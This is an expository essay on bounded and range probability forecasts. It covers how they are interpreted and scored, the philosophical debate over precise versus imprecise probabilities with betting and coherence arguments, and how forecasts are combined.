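# Bounded and directional probability forecasts: how they are elicited, scored and combined

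## What a bounded forecast says

A probability forecast states how likely an event is. Suppose three weather forecasters are asked whether it will rain tomorrow, and they answer "30%", "above 30%" and "20% to 40%". The first is a point forecast, which gives a single probability. The other two are bounded forecasts, which limit the probability without giving its exact value. "Above 30%" is a directional forecast, which has one limit, called the threshold (here 30%). "20% to 40%" is a range forecast, which has two limits.

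Bounded forecasts are common. Mitchell and Ferro, in *Proper Scoring Rules for Interval Probabilistic Forecasts*, point out that meteorological offices around the world issue the chance of rain as a range. Calling an event "more likely than not" is a directional forecast with a threshold of 50%. Two different bounded forecasts can fit the same probability, which two different point forecasts cannot. For example, a 35% chance of rain fits both "above 30%" and "20% to 40%". Taken literally, though, "above 30%" also fits a 99% chance.

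### Four things a range can mean

A speaker who says "20% to 40%" may have a set of probabilities in mind and prefer none of them, which is called an imprecise belief. The smallest and largest probabilities in the set are the lower and upper probability. They can also be read as the prices at which the speaker would buy and sell a bet on the event. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a "credal committee", in which each member holds one precise opinion and the committee as a whole represents one person's belief.

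Adam Elga argues in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010) that no perfectly rational person would hold a range of probabilities instead of an exact one, but he gives an example that makes a range tempting. A stranger on the street pulls some toothpaste, a live jellyfish and some travel-size toothpaste out of a bag, in that order. How likely is it that the next object will be toothpaste? Nobody has statistics on such bags, and the case lacks the symmetry that lets people assign one sixth to each face of a die. Any exact answer, such as 54% or 18%, looks arbitrary, while something like 10% to 80% seems natural. More computing power would not help, because the evidence seems too thin to favour an exact number.

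Other speakers have an exact number but report it coarsely. In Mitchell and Ferro's model, weather forecasters can compute an exact probability but must publish one of a fixed list of ranges. Rounding is a special case. If an office rounds to the nearest 10%, its "20%" means anything from 15% up to, but not including, 25%, so many apparent point forecasts are range forecasts.

Sometimes a forecaster has an exact probability that nobody, including the forecaster, can determine precisely, so a range is the best report anyone can give. The philosopher Isaac Levi compares this to a black box with one number inside, where the range lists the competing guesses at that number. Levi (1985), in *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, distinguishes this from an imprecise belief, where the box may hold several probabilities and the person may use any of them to work out what to do.

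A range can also be a guess at where the speaker's number would settle after more thought. Someone at 30% today might give a range of 20% to 40% because they expect a day's reading to leave them somewhere in it. The range then describes the forecast's resilience, which is how little the speaker expects it to move with more evidence or thought. Two forecasts of 50% can differ a lot in resilience. Reading won't change a 50% forecast that a fair coin will land heads, but checking an atlas will move a 50% guess that the Danube is longer than the Dnieper to nearly 0% or 100%. A speaker who means a range in this way also has a point forecast, which listeners don't learn from the range alone.

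When several people forecast together, the range may span their different answers. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) defines a forecast as a set of probabilities, which can be either one person's belief or a collective report from people whose precise forecasts conflict.

People can act differently on a range that two forecasters share than on two conflicting point forecasts. Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, asked American insurers what they would charge to cover homes against floods, hurricanes and fires, given advice from two risk-modelling firms. In one version, both firms put the chance of damage between 0.5% and 2%. In another, one firm put it at 0.5% and the other at 2%. For a one-year contract, the insurers quoted premiums 8.5% higher for floods and 13.9% higher for hurricanes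 when the firms disagreed than when they shared a range, but 8.3% lower for house fires.

A listener can often tell these meanings apart by asking what would turn the range into one number. If the range is a coarse report, the speaker only needs permission to use decimals, provided they can read their own number. A speaker who is guessing where their number will settle can state their current one. A panel's members can each give their own. A speaker whose belief is itself imprecise can't give one number in any of these ways, and probably only better evidence would narrow the range.

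Readers of a written forecast can seldom ask what its range means. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Six people signed the post, and the wording does not show whether each of them held that range or their separate estimates ran from 35% to 65%.

### Ranges for quantities

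A range for a quantity gives limits on a number or date with a stated confidence, as in "I am 80% sure it will happen between 2028 and 2040." The limits here are years, and the only probability is the 80%. In a bounded forecast such as "20% to 40%", the limits are themselves probabilities.

Both kinds can appear on one page. Lifland and colleagues also report an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. That is a range for a quantity, with METR's confidence in it stated only loosely, whereas the 35–65% is a range forecast.

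In practice, a range for a quantity differs from a range for a probability because people eventually learn the quantity. A date, for example, turns out to lie inside the limits or outside them, and over many ranges given at 80% confidence, about four in five should contain the true value. Nobody ever observes the probability of rain, so nobody can check whether it really lay between 20% and 40%. A range for the probability the speaker would settle on after a day's reading comes closest to a range for a quantity, because the speaker can do the reading and see whether the resulting probability falls inside it. Even then, the range is checked against the speaker's later opinion about the event rather than the event itself.

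A range for a quantity yields probability forecasts. "80% sure, between 2028 and 2040" is a point forecast of 80% that the event happens in those years. It also implies an upper bound of 20% on the chance that it happens before 2028. If the speaker splits the remaining 20% evenly between "earlier" and "later or never", that bound becomes a point forecast of 10%.

### Scoring a single number

The usual measure of a point forecast is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, (p − x)², where p is the forecast and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A 30% forecast of rain scores 0.49 if it rains and 0.09 if it stays dry. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

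The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters expect to do best by reporting what they believe. It is in fact strictly proper, because no other report does as well. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is q and reports p. With probability q the score will be (1 − p)², and with probability 1 − q it will be p². The average of the two, weighted by those chances, is the score the forecaster expects:

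p² − 2pq + q

A forecaster who believes the probability is 30% and reports 0.3 has an expected score of 0.09 − 0.18 + 0.30 = 0.21. Shading the report down to 0.2 gives 0.04 − 0.12 + 0.30 = 0.22, and shading it up to 0.4 also gives 0.22. Reporting 0 gives 0.30. The honest report has the lowest expected score because the formula equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first part is zero when the report matches the belief and positive otherwise, and the second depends only on the belief, so the forecaster cannot reduce it.

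Plausible rules can fail this test. Mitchell and Ferro give the example of absolute error, the unsquared gap between p and x. Its expected value is p + q − 2pq, so a forecaster who believes 30% expects an error of 0.42 from an honest report and 0.30 from a report of 0. Forecasters therefore do best by always reporting 0% or 100%, unless they believe exactly 50%, in which case every report does equally well.

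"Above 30%" doesn't give a single probability p for these formulas. A scorer could use the threshold, 30%, or the midpoint of the allowed range, 65%. If it rains, the threshold scores 0.49 and the midpoint about 0.12, so the forecaster's result depends heavily on the scorer's choice. Whether the rule remains proper after such a choice depends on which ranges the forecaster may pick from.

### Checking bounds against outcomes

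A single day's weather cannot refute a forecast that the chance of rain is above 30%. A dry day is the more likely outcome if the chance is 31%, and it still happens one time in ten if the chance is 90%. Rain can occur at any probability above 30%.

The same is true of "30%" and of any other forecast strictly between 0% and 100%. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, argues that every probability is the output of a prediction method, and that one should judge the method over a set of cases. The Brier score can be calculated for a single forecast, but on his account comparing two forecasts of one event is not enough to validate the methods behind them.

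The natural check on forecasts over a set of cases is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a hundred events are each given a probability of 60%, about sixty should happen. Höltgen states this more generally: the sum of the probabilities, equal or not, should match the number of events that occur. For bounded forecasts he gives a weaker version, in which the number that occur should lie between the sum of the lower limits and the sum of the upper limits.

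Twenty statements of "above 30%" imply that at least about six of the events should happen, because the lower limits add up to 20 × 0.3 = 6. The upper limits are all 100%, so there is no maximum below 20. Twenty statements of "20% to 40%" imply between about four and eight events. For a mix of ten statements of "above 30%", five of "above 80%" and five of "below 10%", the lower limits add up to 7 and the upper limits to 15.5.

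The word "about" matters with so few cases. Suppose the events are independent and the true chance of each is barely over 30%, so every statement is correct. Fewer than six events will still happen in roughly 42% of such batches, so five is hardly evidence against the forecaster. Two or fewer would happen less than 4% of the time and would be good evidence. The check is more precise with two hundred statements, where fewer than fifty events would happen only about 5% of the time.

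The larger weakness is that a forecaster can pass with uninformative forecasts. "Above 0%" always passes, because its limits, summed over a batch, are zero and the total number of events. Höltgen notes this about the nearly identical forecast "0% to 100%". Twenty forecasts of "above 5%" pass if at least one of the events happens. Errors can also cancel out. If a forecaster says "above 30%" for ten events that are certain and ten that are impossible, ten will happen and the batch will pass, although half the forecasts were badly wrong. A useful measure would have to reward forecasters for a higher threshold or a narrower range as well as for staying within the limits.

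### Three views, and what divides them

Elga holds that perfect rationality requires an exact probability for every event, and many people who collect forecasts conclude that a forecaster should always give one number. Levi, like the philosopher James Joyce and the statistician Peter Walley, holds that belief is often a range, and should be, because an exact number based on thin evidence would be "unwarranted and arbitrary". Mitchell and Ferro assume that a bound is an incomplete report of a number that the forecaster has but does not fully disclose.

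Levi complains that his opponents demand a single number and also treat bounds as incomplete reports of it. When a critic objects that any exact number would be arbitrary, they reply that the critic has a number but lacks the self-knowledge to state it. Levi thinks this reply replaces the objection with a more harmless one.

Part of the dispute is about whether people who give a range have a single probability in mind. If the range is an incomplete report of that probability, they should be able to give the exact number when asked. Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2019), in *Precise or Imprecise Probabilities?*, asked people in the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running American survey of older people, how likely they were to develop late-onset dementia. They allowed for rounding and still found that nearly half of the respondents held imprecise probabilities.

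The Brier score rewards forecasters for reporting an honest probability, but it is much less clear that any scoring rule can do the same for a range. If none can, people who ask for ranges have to trust forecasters to report them honestly.

The remaining questions are practical and arise whichever view is right. Coarse forecasts discard information, but how much accuracy is lost depends on whether the finer distinctions were informative. Listeners may also infer more from a bound than it literally means. "Above 30%" is consistent with 95%, but few people who believed 95% would put it that way. Anyone who collects forecasts will eventually have some people who answered "25%" and others who answered "above 30%", and will have to decide how to include the second group in the average.

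## The case for giving one number

Elga defends exact probabilities on the grounds that they let people decide how to act. He grants that any exact number can look arbitrary when there is little evidence. But someone with an exact probability should choose the option with the highest expected value, which is the average of its possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. Anyone who thinks a rational person can hold a range must also explain how that person should choose, and Elga argues that no acceptable explanation exists.

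### Two bets on rain

Suppose a bookmaker offers you two bets on tomorrow's weather, one straight after the other. With bet A you lose $10 if it rains and win $15 if it stays dry. With bet B you win $15 if it rains and lose $10 if it stays dry. You know from the start that you will be offered both bets, you will learn nothing about the weather in between, and you care only about money and value every dollar equally.

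| Bets you accept | If it rains | If it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| A only | −$10 | +$15 |
| B only | +$15 | −$10 |
| Both | +$5 | +$5 |
| Neither | $0 | $0 |

Accepting both bets earns $5 whether or not it rains, so refusing both is a mistake whatever you believe about rain. Elga's premise is only that a rational person accepts at least one. Someone almost certain of rain, for example, does better with B alone.

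Anyone who bets according to an exact probability follows this rule. If you put the chance of rain at x, bet A has an expected value of 15 − 25x dollars, which is positive when x is below 60%. Bet B has an expected value of 25x − 10 dollars, which is positive when x is above 40%. The two values always add up to $5, so at least one is positive. You can also evaluate each bet without thinking about the other.

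If your belief is a range from 10% to 80%, bet A is worth anything from −$5 to $12.50, depending on which probability in the range you use, and bet B anything from −$7.50 to $10. Under the natural rule, you may choose any option that does best on at least one probability in your range. You may then refuse A because rain could be 80% likely, and a moment later refuse B because it could be only 10% likely, but by refusing both you give up a certain $5.

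A narrower range has the same problem. If you put the chance of rain at 20% to 40%, the bookmaker can offer a bet that loses $65 if it rains and wins $35 otherwise, then one that wins $75 if it rains and loses $25 otherwise. You may refuse the first because it is a bad bet if the chance is above 35%, and the second because it is a bad bet if the chance is below 25%. Taking both would have earned you $10 whether or not it rained. The bookmaker can construct a pair like this for any range.

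One repair is to bet as if your probability were the midpoint of the range, here 45%. A ticket that pays $100 if it rains would then be worth exactly $45 to you. Elga objects that this exact price is as arbitrary as the exact belief that the range was supposed to avoid. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), Elga adds that the rule is worse than he had thought, because people who follow it may not bet like anyone with exact probabilities, a point he credits to the philosopher Sarah Moss. Suppose all you know about a three-way election is that Ann has at least a 50% chance. Bob's chance, Cat's chance and the chance that one of them wins could then each be anything from 0% to 50%. All three midpoints are 25%, although the chance that one of them wins has to equal Bob's chance plus Cat's.

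Another fix is to let your choices narrow your range. If you refuse bet A, your range shrinks to 60% to 80%, and bet B becomes attractive. But under this rule, choosing to wear a rain poncho would make you more confident of rain, even though your choice of clothes isn't evidence about the weather.

### Planning ahead

The more promising replies let you consider the two bets together. You might refuse A only as part of a plan to accept B, and then keep to the plan. Or you might judge whole policies instead of single bets. In an online discussion of Elga's paper in July 2026, one commenter argued that you face one choice among the four rows of the table. "Both" beats "neither" in any weather, so you can rule out "neither" without a probability, and your range allows any of the other three.

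Elga replies with the example of Sally, who gives a wide range of probabilities for rain and cares only about money. In one case she has just refused bet A and is now offered bet B. In the other she is only ever offered bet B. Her beliefs are the same in both cases, and so are the sums she can win or lose by accepting B. Yet the planning and policy replies require her to accept B in the first case but allow her to refuse it in the second. Elga sees no reason for a rule against breaking plans if Sally doesn't mind breaking them.

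The policy reply succeeds fully if Sally can commit herself in advance. If she leaves a broker written instructions covering both bets, she makes a single choice among four policies, and even the widest range rules out "neither". The difficulty arises only when she decides about B afresh. Philosophers who study intentions have long disagreed about whether her earlier refusal then gives her a reason to accept B, and Elga doesn't claim to settle the question. He also has no further argument for his main premise, that refusing both bets is irrational. Levi rejects that premise, and Elga can only ask readers to picture someone refusing both bets and agree with him.

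A different reply needs no plan. Suppose you judge every option by its worst expected value across your range, a rule known as maximin. Either bet alone has a worst case below zero, so you would refuse it. Since you know that both are coming, however, you can work out what you will do later:

- If you have accepted A, accepting B guarantees $5, while refusing it leaves you with A alone and a worst case of −$5. You will accept B.
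- If you have refused A, accepting B has a worst case of −$7.50, while refusing it costs nothing. You will refuse B.

Your choice about A is therefore a choice between a certain $5 and nothing, so you accept A. Elga concedes in the errata that his argument does not work against this rule, but he points out that the rule, strangely, sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information.

Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, doubts that people with ranges can predict their own bets this well. Consider a ticket that costs 45 cents and pays $1 if it rains in London on a distant New Year's Day. Most people would decide on a whim whether to buy it, and might choose differently five minutes later. Mahtani takes this instability to be typical of imprecise belief. If so, a reply that works only for perfectly predictable bettors does not cover the typical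 person with imprecise beliefs, whom it was meant to defend.

Rohan Sud's rule, proposed in *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences* (2013), doesn't depend on such predictions. It has you choose now so that nothing you may later do can lead to a bad result. You accept A, because refusing it could leave you with neither bet. Sud proves that the rule works for any series of two-way choices between bets on one event, but shows that it fails when there are three options at a time. In Sud's example, a contestant with no idea how likely an event is picks one of doors 1 to 3, and then one of doors 4 to 6. The contestant's range permits any door in the second round, and for every first door there is a second that makes the pair a mistake. Door 1 followed by door 5, for instance, pays $5 if the event happens and $9 if it doesn't, while door 2 followed by door 6 would have paid $7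 and $12.

All of these replies have problems, but so does Elga's own conclusion. Mahtani points out that Elga's view makes nearly everyone irrational, because almost everyone bets unstably on questions like London's weather. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article adds that a shortage of good decision rules would not show that beliefs are exact. Similar reasoning would prove that any two goods can be ranked against each other, which seems too strong.

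The argument therefore shows a practical advantage of acting on a single number, but probably not that a rational belief must be one. People who use the same number can decide separately, at different times, without jointly passing up a guaranteed gain, while people who use a range have to coordinate. If one department in an organisation decides about bet A and another about bet B, they have a reason to agree on 45% even if nobody believes exactly 45%.

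### What forecasters can do with a number

Some reasons for giving one number don't depend on what a perfectly rational person would believe. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) begins with the harm that vague words can do. In 1961 President Kennedy asked the joint chiefs of staff about the planned invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. They thought its chance of success was roughly 30%, but told him that it had "a fair chance". The general who wrote the report later said that they had expected people to take this as "not too good". Kennedy allegedly took it as something better, and the invasion failed.

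A forecaster who uses vague words is also hard to prove wrong. If the invasion had succeeded, the chiefs could have pointed out that they gave it a fair chance. When it failed, they could say that a fair chance is not a good one. Nobody, including the chiefs, can learn from such a record whether they were good judges of military plans.

This argument is strongest against verbal forecasts and weaker against bounds. A forecast of "20% to 40%" would have warned Kennedy about as well as "30%". A forecast of "above 30%" would have been much less useful to him, and would have protected the forecaster from blame almost as well as "a fair chance".

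A point forecast gets a Brier score whatever happens. One score says little about a forecaster's skill, but hundreds can say a lot.

The Good Judgment Project, a research team that Mellers and Tetlock helped to lead, won a series of forecasting tournaments that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of its volunteers put probabilities on more than 500 events. Each year the team grouped together the most accurate 2%. These forecasters stayed accurate in later years, whereas people who had merely been lucky would have slipped back towards the average. The team needed a score for every forecast to find them, and ranges would have been much harder to score.

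Point forecasts are also easy to combine. The team's best method converted each probability to odds, took the geometric mean of the odds (for three forecasts, the cube root of their product), and raised the result to a power estimated from past data. For example, forecasts of 60%, 70% and 80% correspond to odds of 1.5, 2.33 and 4, whose geometric mean is 2.41, or a probability of about 71%. An illustrative power of 2 raises the odds to 5.8 and the probability to about 85%. A power above 1 makes sense when each forecaster knows something the others don't, because the group then has more evidence than its average member. A forecast of "above 60%" can't be entered in this formula because it doesn't correspond to a single value for the odds.

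A single number is also convenient for decisions. Suppose a town can spend $30,000 on flood defences that would prevent $100,000 of damage if a flood came. Spending the money pays off on average if the chance of a flood is above 30%. The council can decide from a forecast of 25% or 35%, but not from "20% to 40%". It could also decide from "above 30%" or "40% to 60%", so it needs an exact number only if the range includes 30%.

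These advantages concern the reported number, which may differ from what the forecaster believes. Somebody with an imprecise belief can still enter 45% in a tournament because the form requires a single number. DiGiovanni (2025) makes this distinction in *Should you go with your best guess?* and argues that good scores in geopolitics don't settle how precise beliefs should be, especially on unfamiliar questions that pose different difficulties. Tournament results suggest that the best forecasters' fine distinctions carry information, but they can't show this for questions unlike any that have been scored.

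### One number and its resilience

Many people give a range because an exact figure sounds too confident. They can instead give the figure with its resilience, meaning how much they expect it to change with more work, as in "12%, but I'd expect to move about 6 points if I spent a day on it." Rounding to "about 10%" is less informative, because listeners can't tell whether the speaker is unsure by two points or by twenty. Forecasters also need to state the amount of work, since a forecast may stay the same after another hour's thought but change after a month's research.

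Rosa and Tom each forecast a 50% chance, but for different events. Rosa has read every poll for a close election and expects a day of further reading to move her to 48% or 52%, with equal chances. Tom knows almost nothing about a coming vote in a foreign parliament and expects a day of reading to move him to 20% or 80%, also with equal chances. In each case the two later figures must average 50%, because a forecaster who expected to end up higher on average should raise the forecast now.

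If Tom and Rosa have to act at once, the difference between them doesn't matter. Both expect no profit from a ticket that costs $50 and pays $100 if the event happens, and both expect a Brier score of 0.25. If they can wait a day, Tom's reading is worth much more than Rosa's. He has an even chance of reaching 80%, when he would expect a $30 profit on the ticket, and he can decline it if he falls to 20%, so the reading is worth $15 to him. The same calculation gives $1 for Rosa. Tom also expects his reading to improve his Brier score to 0.16, while hers would barely change.

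Each of them should use the same facts to decide how to respond to disagreement. If a well-informed friend says 70%, Tom should probably move most of the way to 70%, and Rosa should move only a little unless the friend has seen something that the polls missed.

Ranges of "48% to 52%" and "20% to 80%" would convey some of this, and a listener could recover both forecasts from the midpoints. The midpoint is misleading when a forecast could move further in one direction than the other. For example, a forecaster at 10% might expect more reading to leave them at 1% or, less probably, at 40%. The midpoint of that range is 20.5%, about twice the actual forecast.

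People can check statements of resilience by doing the reading and seeing how far the forecast moves. If Tom expects many of his forecasts to move by 30 points and they typically move by 5, he is underrating what he already knows.

This format suits people who have a single probability but are unsure how long they will hold it. Someone with an imprecise belief could report how much their range might shift with more reading, but would still have to make up a single number.

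## The case for giving a range

If you have tossed a coin a hundred times and seen fifty heads, you should put the chance of heads on the next toss at about 50%. A second coin comes from a factory that makes coins of every bias, and nobody has tossed it. You have no more reason to expect heads than tails, so if you have to give one number, it will also be 50%, even though you have plenty of evidence about the first coin and none about this one. Joyce would keep the exact 50% for the tested coin and represent your belief about the untested one by a set of probabilities from 0% to 100%.

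People who prefer exact numbers can tell the coins apart by how resilient each forecast is to new evidence. If you start by treating every bias as equally likely, a head on the next toss moves your forecast to 50.5% for the tested coin and 67% for the untested one. Before that toss, a ticket that pays $1 on heads is worth 50 cents with either coin. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article points out, it doesn't seem unreasonable to prefer the ticket on the tested coin.

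Daniel Ellsberg described a similar preference in 1961. An urn holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the rest are blue or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first choice implies that red is more likely than blue, but the second implies the opposite, because yellow wins in both bets. No exact probabilities fit both choices, but a range does if the person judges each bet by its lowest possible chance of winning. The chance of blue could be anything from zero to two thirds, so a bet on blue might have no chance, while a bet on red has one third. "Red or yellow" might have only one third, while "blue or yellow" has exactly two thirds.

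These people can't be hiding a single probability, because no single probability would lead to their choices. They may still be making a mistake, or, as the economists Al-Najjar and Weinstein explain it, they may suspect that whoever offers the bet has rigged the urn. Some experiments have also found these choices to be rarer than people usually assume.

An exact forecast for the untested coin commits you to other exact forecasts. If you treat every bias as equally likely, then every number of heads in a hundred tosses, from 0 to 100, is equally likely too. Your chance of seeing fewer than 17 heads is then 17/101, which is 1/606 higher than the chance of rolling a one with a fair die. Jennifer Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, quotes Joyce asking whether you know enough about the coin to say that betting on the die instead would be a mistake.

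### Buying and selling prices

Most probability theory assumes that a person has one rate for betting both on and against an event. Walley (1996), in *Measures of uncertainty in expert systems*, calls this assumption a "dogma of precision" and drops it. In Walley's theory you have separate buying and selling prices for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. If your range is 20% to 40%, you will buy the ticket at any price below 20 cents and sell it at any price above 40 cents. At 30 cents you may reasonably buy, sell or do nothing. Someone who puts rain at exactly 30% will buy at any price below 30 cents and sell at any price above it.

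Your prices for rain also fix your prices for a dry day. If you sell a rain ticket for 40 cents, you gain 40 cents if it stays dry and lose 60 cents if it rains. Buying a dry-day ticket for 60 cents gives the same result. A range of 20% to 40% for rain therefore implies a range of 60% to 80% for no rain.

Many writers on upper and lower probabilities took them to be limits on one correct but unknown number. Walley thinks that in most problems no such number exists. He compares the limits to the years 400 and 300 BC, which enclose Aristotle's lifetime. Anyone can tighten those limits, but never to a single date, because his life spanned many years. The comparison also answers the complaint that two limits take twice as much precision as one number, since loose limits take less precision than an exact number.

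Levi reaches a similar view by thinking about conflict. A committee whose members disagree has no single opinion, and Levi argues that one person can be divided in the same way. Averaging the opinions would remove the conflict, but it can also remove something the members agree on. Suppose two members both consider two events unrelated, but one gives each event a probability of one third and the other gives each two thirds. The average for each event is 50%, so the chance that both happen should be 25% if they are unrelated. But the average of the members' figures for both happening (1/9 and 4/9) is about 28%, so the averaged opinion no longer treats the events as unrelated. Defenders of the average can reasonably reply that if you don't know which member is right, the first event's happening is evidence for the member who gave the higher probabilities, so you should then consider the second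 event more likely.

### Limits that fit together

Ranges can contradict each other. Lecture slides from NC State University (2022) give the example of someone who sells one ticket on each of four outcomes, exactly one of which must happen. Each ticket costs 20 cents and pays $1 if its outcome happens, so the seller collects 80 cents and always pays out $1. Selling at these prices implies that each outcome has at most a 20% chance, but these limits can't all be right because they add up to only 80%.

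Even if your limits don't guarantee that you lose money, one of them can be looser than the others imply. Suppose you say that a football team has at least a 50% chance of winning, at least a 20% chance of drawing and at most a 40% chance of losing. You would then pay 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the team wins, and 20 cents for one that pays $1 if it draws. Buying both is the same as selling a ticket on a loss for 30 cents, so your selling price for that ticket should be 30 cents, not 40. In Walley's theory, prices are coherent if combining the other bets you accept can't improve any of them in this way. *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability* (Walley, 1999) gives an equivalent test, which is whether some set of exact probabilities has your lower limits as its smallest values and your upper limits as its largest.

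The same reasoning limits the probabilities of events that nobody has forecast. Suppose you put the chance of rain at 60% to 70% on Saturday and 70% to 80% on Sunday, and have no view on how the two days are related. You would pay 60 cents for a Saturday ticket and 70 cents for a Sunday ticket, or $1.30 for the pair. The pair pays $2 if it rains on both days and at most $1 otherwise, so it never pays more than a dollar bill plus a ticket on rain both days. That ticket must be worth at least 30 cents to you. It can't be worth more than 70 cents, because rain on both days is no more likely than rain on Saturday. Your ranges imply a 30% to 70% chance of rain on both days and, by similar reasoning, a 70% to 100% chance of rain on at least one.

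These limits are wide because you have given so little information. If you add that the two days are independent, the range for rain on both narrows to between 42% and 56%. Even exact figures for each day don't determine the chance of rain on both unless the forecaster also says how the days are related. In Walley's example, two events each have a probability of exactly 50%, and the chance that both happen could be anything from 0% to 50%.

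People can also set limits on probabilities without giving any numbers. In another of Walley's examples, someone judges that a football team is no more likely to win than not, that a win is at least as likely as a draw, and that a draw is at least as likely as a loss. These judgements put the probability of a win between 1/3 and 1/2, a draw between 1/4 and 1/2, and a loss between 0 and 1/3. One popular way to choose a single forecast within these limits is to pick the most evenly spread one, which gives each outcome 1/3. But someone who knew nothing about the match would get the same forecast, so the three judgements make no difference to it.

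Recording only the ranges loses information too. A win at 1/3, a draw at 1/2 and a loss at 1/6 fits all three ranges but contradicts the judgement that a win is at least as likely as a draw. If you then learn that the team didn't lose, the original judgements imply at least a 50% chance that it won, while the ranges imply only at least 40%. Someone who collects ranges for several related events should therefore also ask how their probabilities compare.

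### Choosing 0.2 over 0.3

DiGiovanni argues for ranges on the grounds that choosing a single probability can be arbitrary. If you have weighed all your evidence and it gives you no reason to prefer 0.2 to 0.3, you should suspend judgement between them, and you can represent your belief by a set that contains both.

DiGiovanni's main example is whether pausing AI development would lower or raise the risk of an existential catastrophe. A pause might give safety research time to catch up, or it might give less careful developers an advantage. Someone who has thought about this for a long time may be unable to say which effect is more likely, but may not think they are equally likely.

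A small piece of new evidence can change your view if your forecast is exactly 50%, but not if it is a wide range around 50%. Nearly 34,000 people signed an open letter supporting a pause. Suppose the number rises to 40,000, and you treat the extra signatures as weak evidence that a pause would help. If you had put the probability that it would help at exactly 50%, you should now favour the pause. If your range was 30% to 70%, every probability in it rises slightly, but the range still extends to both sides of 50%, so you still have no view.

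In *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, Jesse Clifton imagines a friend who says that the chance of rain tomorrow is 0.50496847. Most people would find this silly, and Clifton thinks they would still find it silly if the friend replied that leaving out decimals throws away information, or that imprecise people can lose money to clever bookmakers. But these are the usual arguments against ranges of any width. Clifton concludes that if they don't justify eight decimal places, the only remaining question is how wide a range should be.

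Readers of Clifton's post gave two good answers. One was that exact probabilities describe an ideal reasoner whom people can only approximate, so a person's failure to reach eight decimals proves little. The other was that the friend's figure is silly because it suggests a resilience that no weather forecast has, and because hardly any decision depends on the difference between it and 0.5. These answers work for rain but less well for the pause, where more careful reasoning might not produce a number and the decision depends on which side of 50% the probability falls.

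You can average over a range to get one number, for example by giving 45% more weight than 65% if it seems more plausible, but DiGiovanni argues that the weights are usually as arbitrary as the number they replace. Equal weights don't solve the problem, because they depend on how you describe the possibilities. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one metre. If you treat equal ranges of side length as equally likely, the chance that a cube's side is under half a metre is 1/2. If you do the same with the area of a face, the chance is 1/4, and with volume it is 1/8.

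DiGiovanni doubts that the number you would name under pressure is always slightly better than nothing, because intuitions about unfamiliar subjects may be biased in ways that nobody can check. If so, that weakens one reason for giving such a number instead of a range.

### Whether the ends are arbitrary too

Carr argues that the charge of arbitrariness also applies to ranges. Suppose you say that the chance of pulling toothpaste from the stranger's bag in Elga's example is between 0.2 and 0.8. It is hard to say why the upper end should be 0.8 rather than 0.80001. Evidence that is too unclear to justify one exact number also seems too unclear to justify two exact endpoints.

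Carr considers three replies. A defender of ranges could say that both ranges are acceptable, but then a defender of exact numbers can say the same about 0.2 and 0.3. The second is that the only proper range is 0% to 100% unless you know the objective chances. People rarely know these, so nearly every forecast would become useless. The third and most natural is that the edges of the range are blurred, with probabilities near the middle counting for more than those near the ends. Carr thinks this reply gives up the case for ranges, because a weighted set of probabilities looks just like the belief of someone who is unsure which probability the evidence supports, and such a person can still have an exact probability for toothpaste.

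Carr's own view is that you should have one number and be uncertain whether it is the right response to your evidence. If someone asked you Joyce's question about the die, you would say you aren't sure the evidence justifies 17/101. Carr deliberately doesn't say which number you should have, because on this view you can't know which is rational. The view shows that you don't need a range when your evidence is unclear, but it doesn't help someone choose between 0.2 and 0.3.

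DiGiovanni concedes that the ends of a range are arbitrary and that beliefs are probably too vague for any exact description, but he argues that a range is still less arbitrary than a single number. Betting partly supports him. If you move your forecast from 50% to 51%, you go from selling a 50.5-cent ticket to buying it. Moving the top of your range from 80% to 81% only takes you from selling an 80.5-cent ticket to having no view on it. So if you act only when every probability in the range favours the same choice, an arbitrary end can change whether you act, but it can't reverse your choice.

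The ends of a range matter much more once you start learning from evidence. Suppose you get three pieces of evidence for a theory, each nine times as likely if the theory is true as if it is false. A range of 1% to 99% becomes 88% to nearly 100%. If the range had started at 0.1%, its lower end would rise only to 42%. A range of 0% to 100% would not move, because evidence cannot change a probability of 0% or 100%. Walley accepts that this complete ignorance never ends, and recommends starting from a slightly narrower range. How much narrower is an arbitrary choice, and it can decide the result when there are only a few pieces of evidence.

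### Learning that widens a range

New evidence sometimes widens a range, an effect known as dilation. In an example from the philosopher Roger White, you know very little about a claim. Suppose your range for it is 10% to 90%. A friend who knows whether the claim is true writes it on one side of a fair coin and its denial on the other, with the true one on the heads side. The friend paints over the original markings, so you can't tell which side is heads, and tosses the coin. You see it land with the claim facing up.

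Before you looked, your chance of heads was exactly 50%. You now know that the coin landed heads if the claim is true and tails if it is false. Seeing the claim gives you no evidence about whether it is true, because a fair toss was equally likely to show either side. Your range for heads is therefore the same as your range for the claim, 10% to 90%. It would be the same if you had seen the denial. White objects that if you know you will have the wide range whatever you see, you should have it already.

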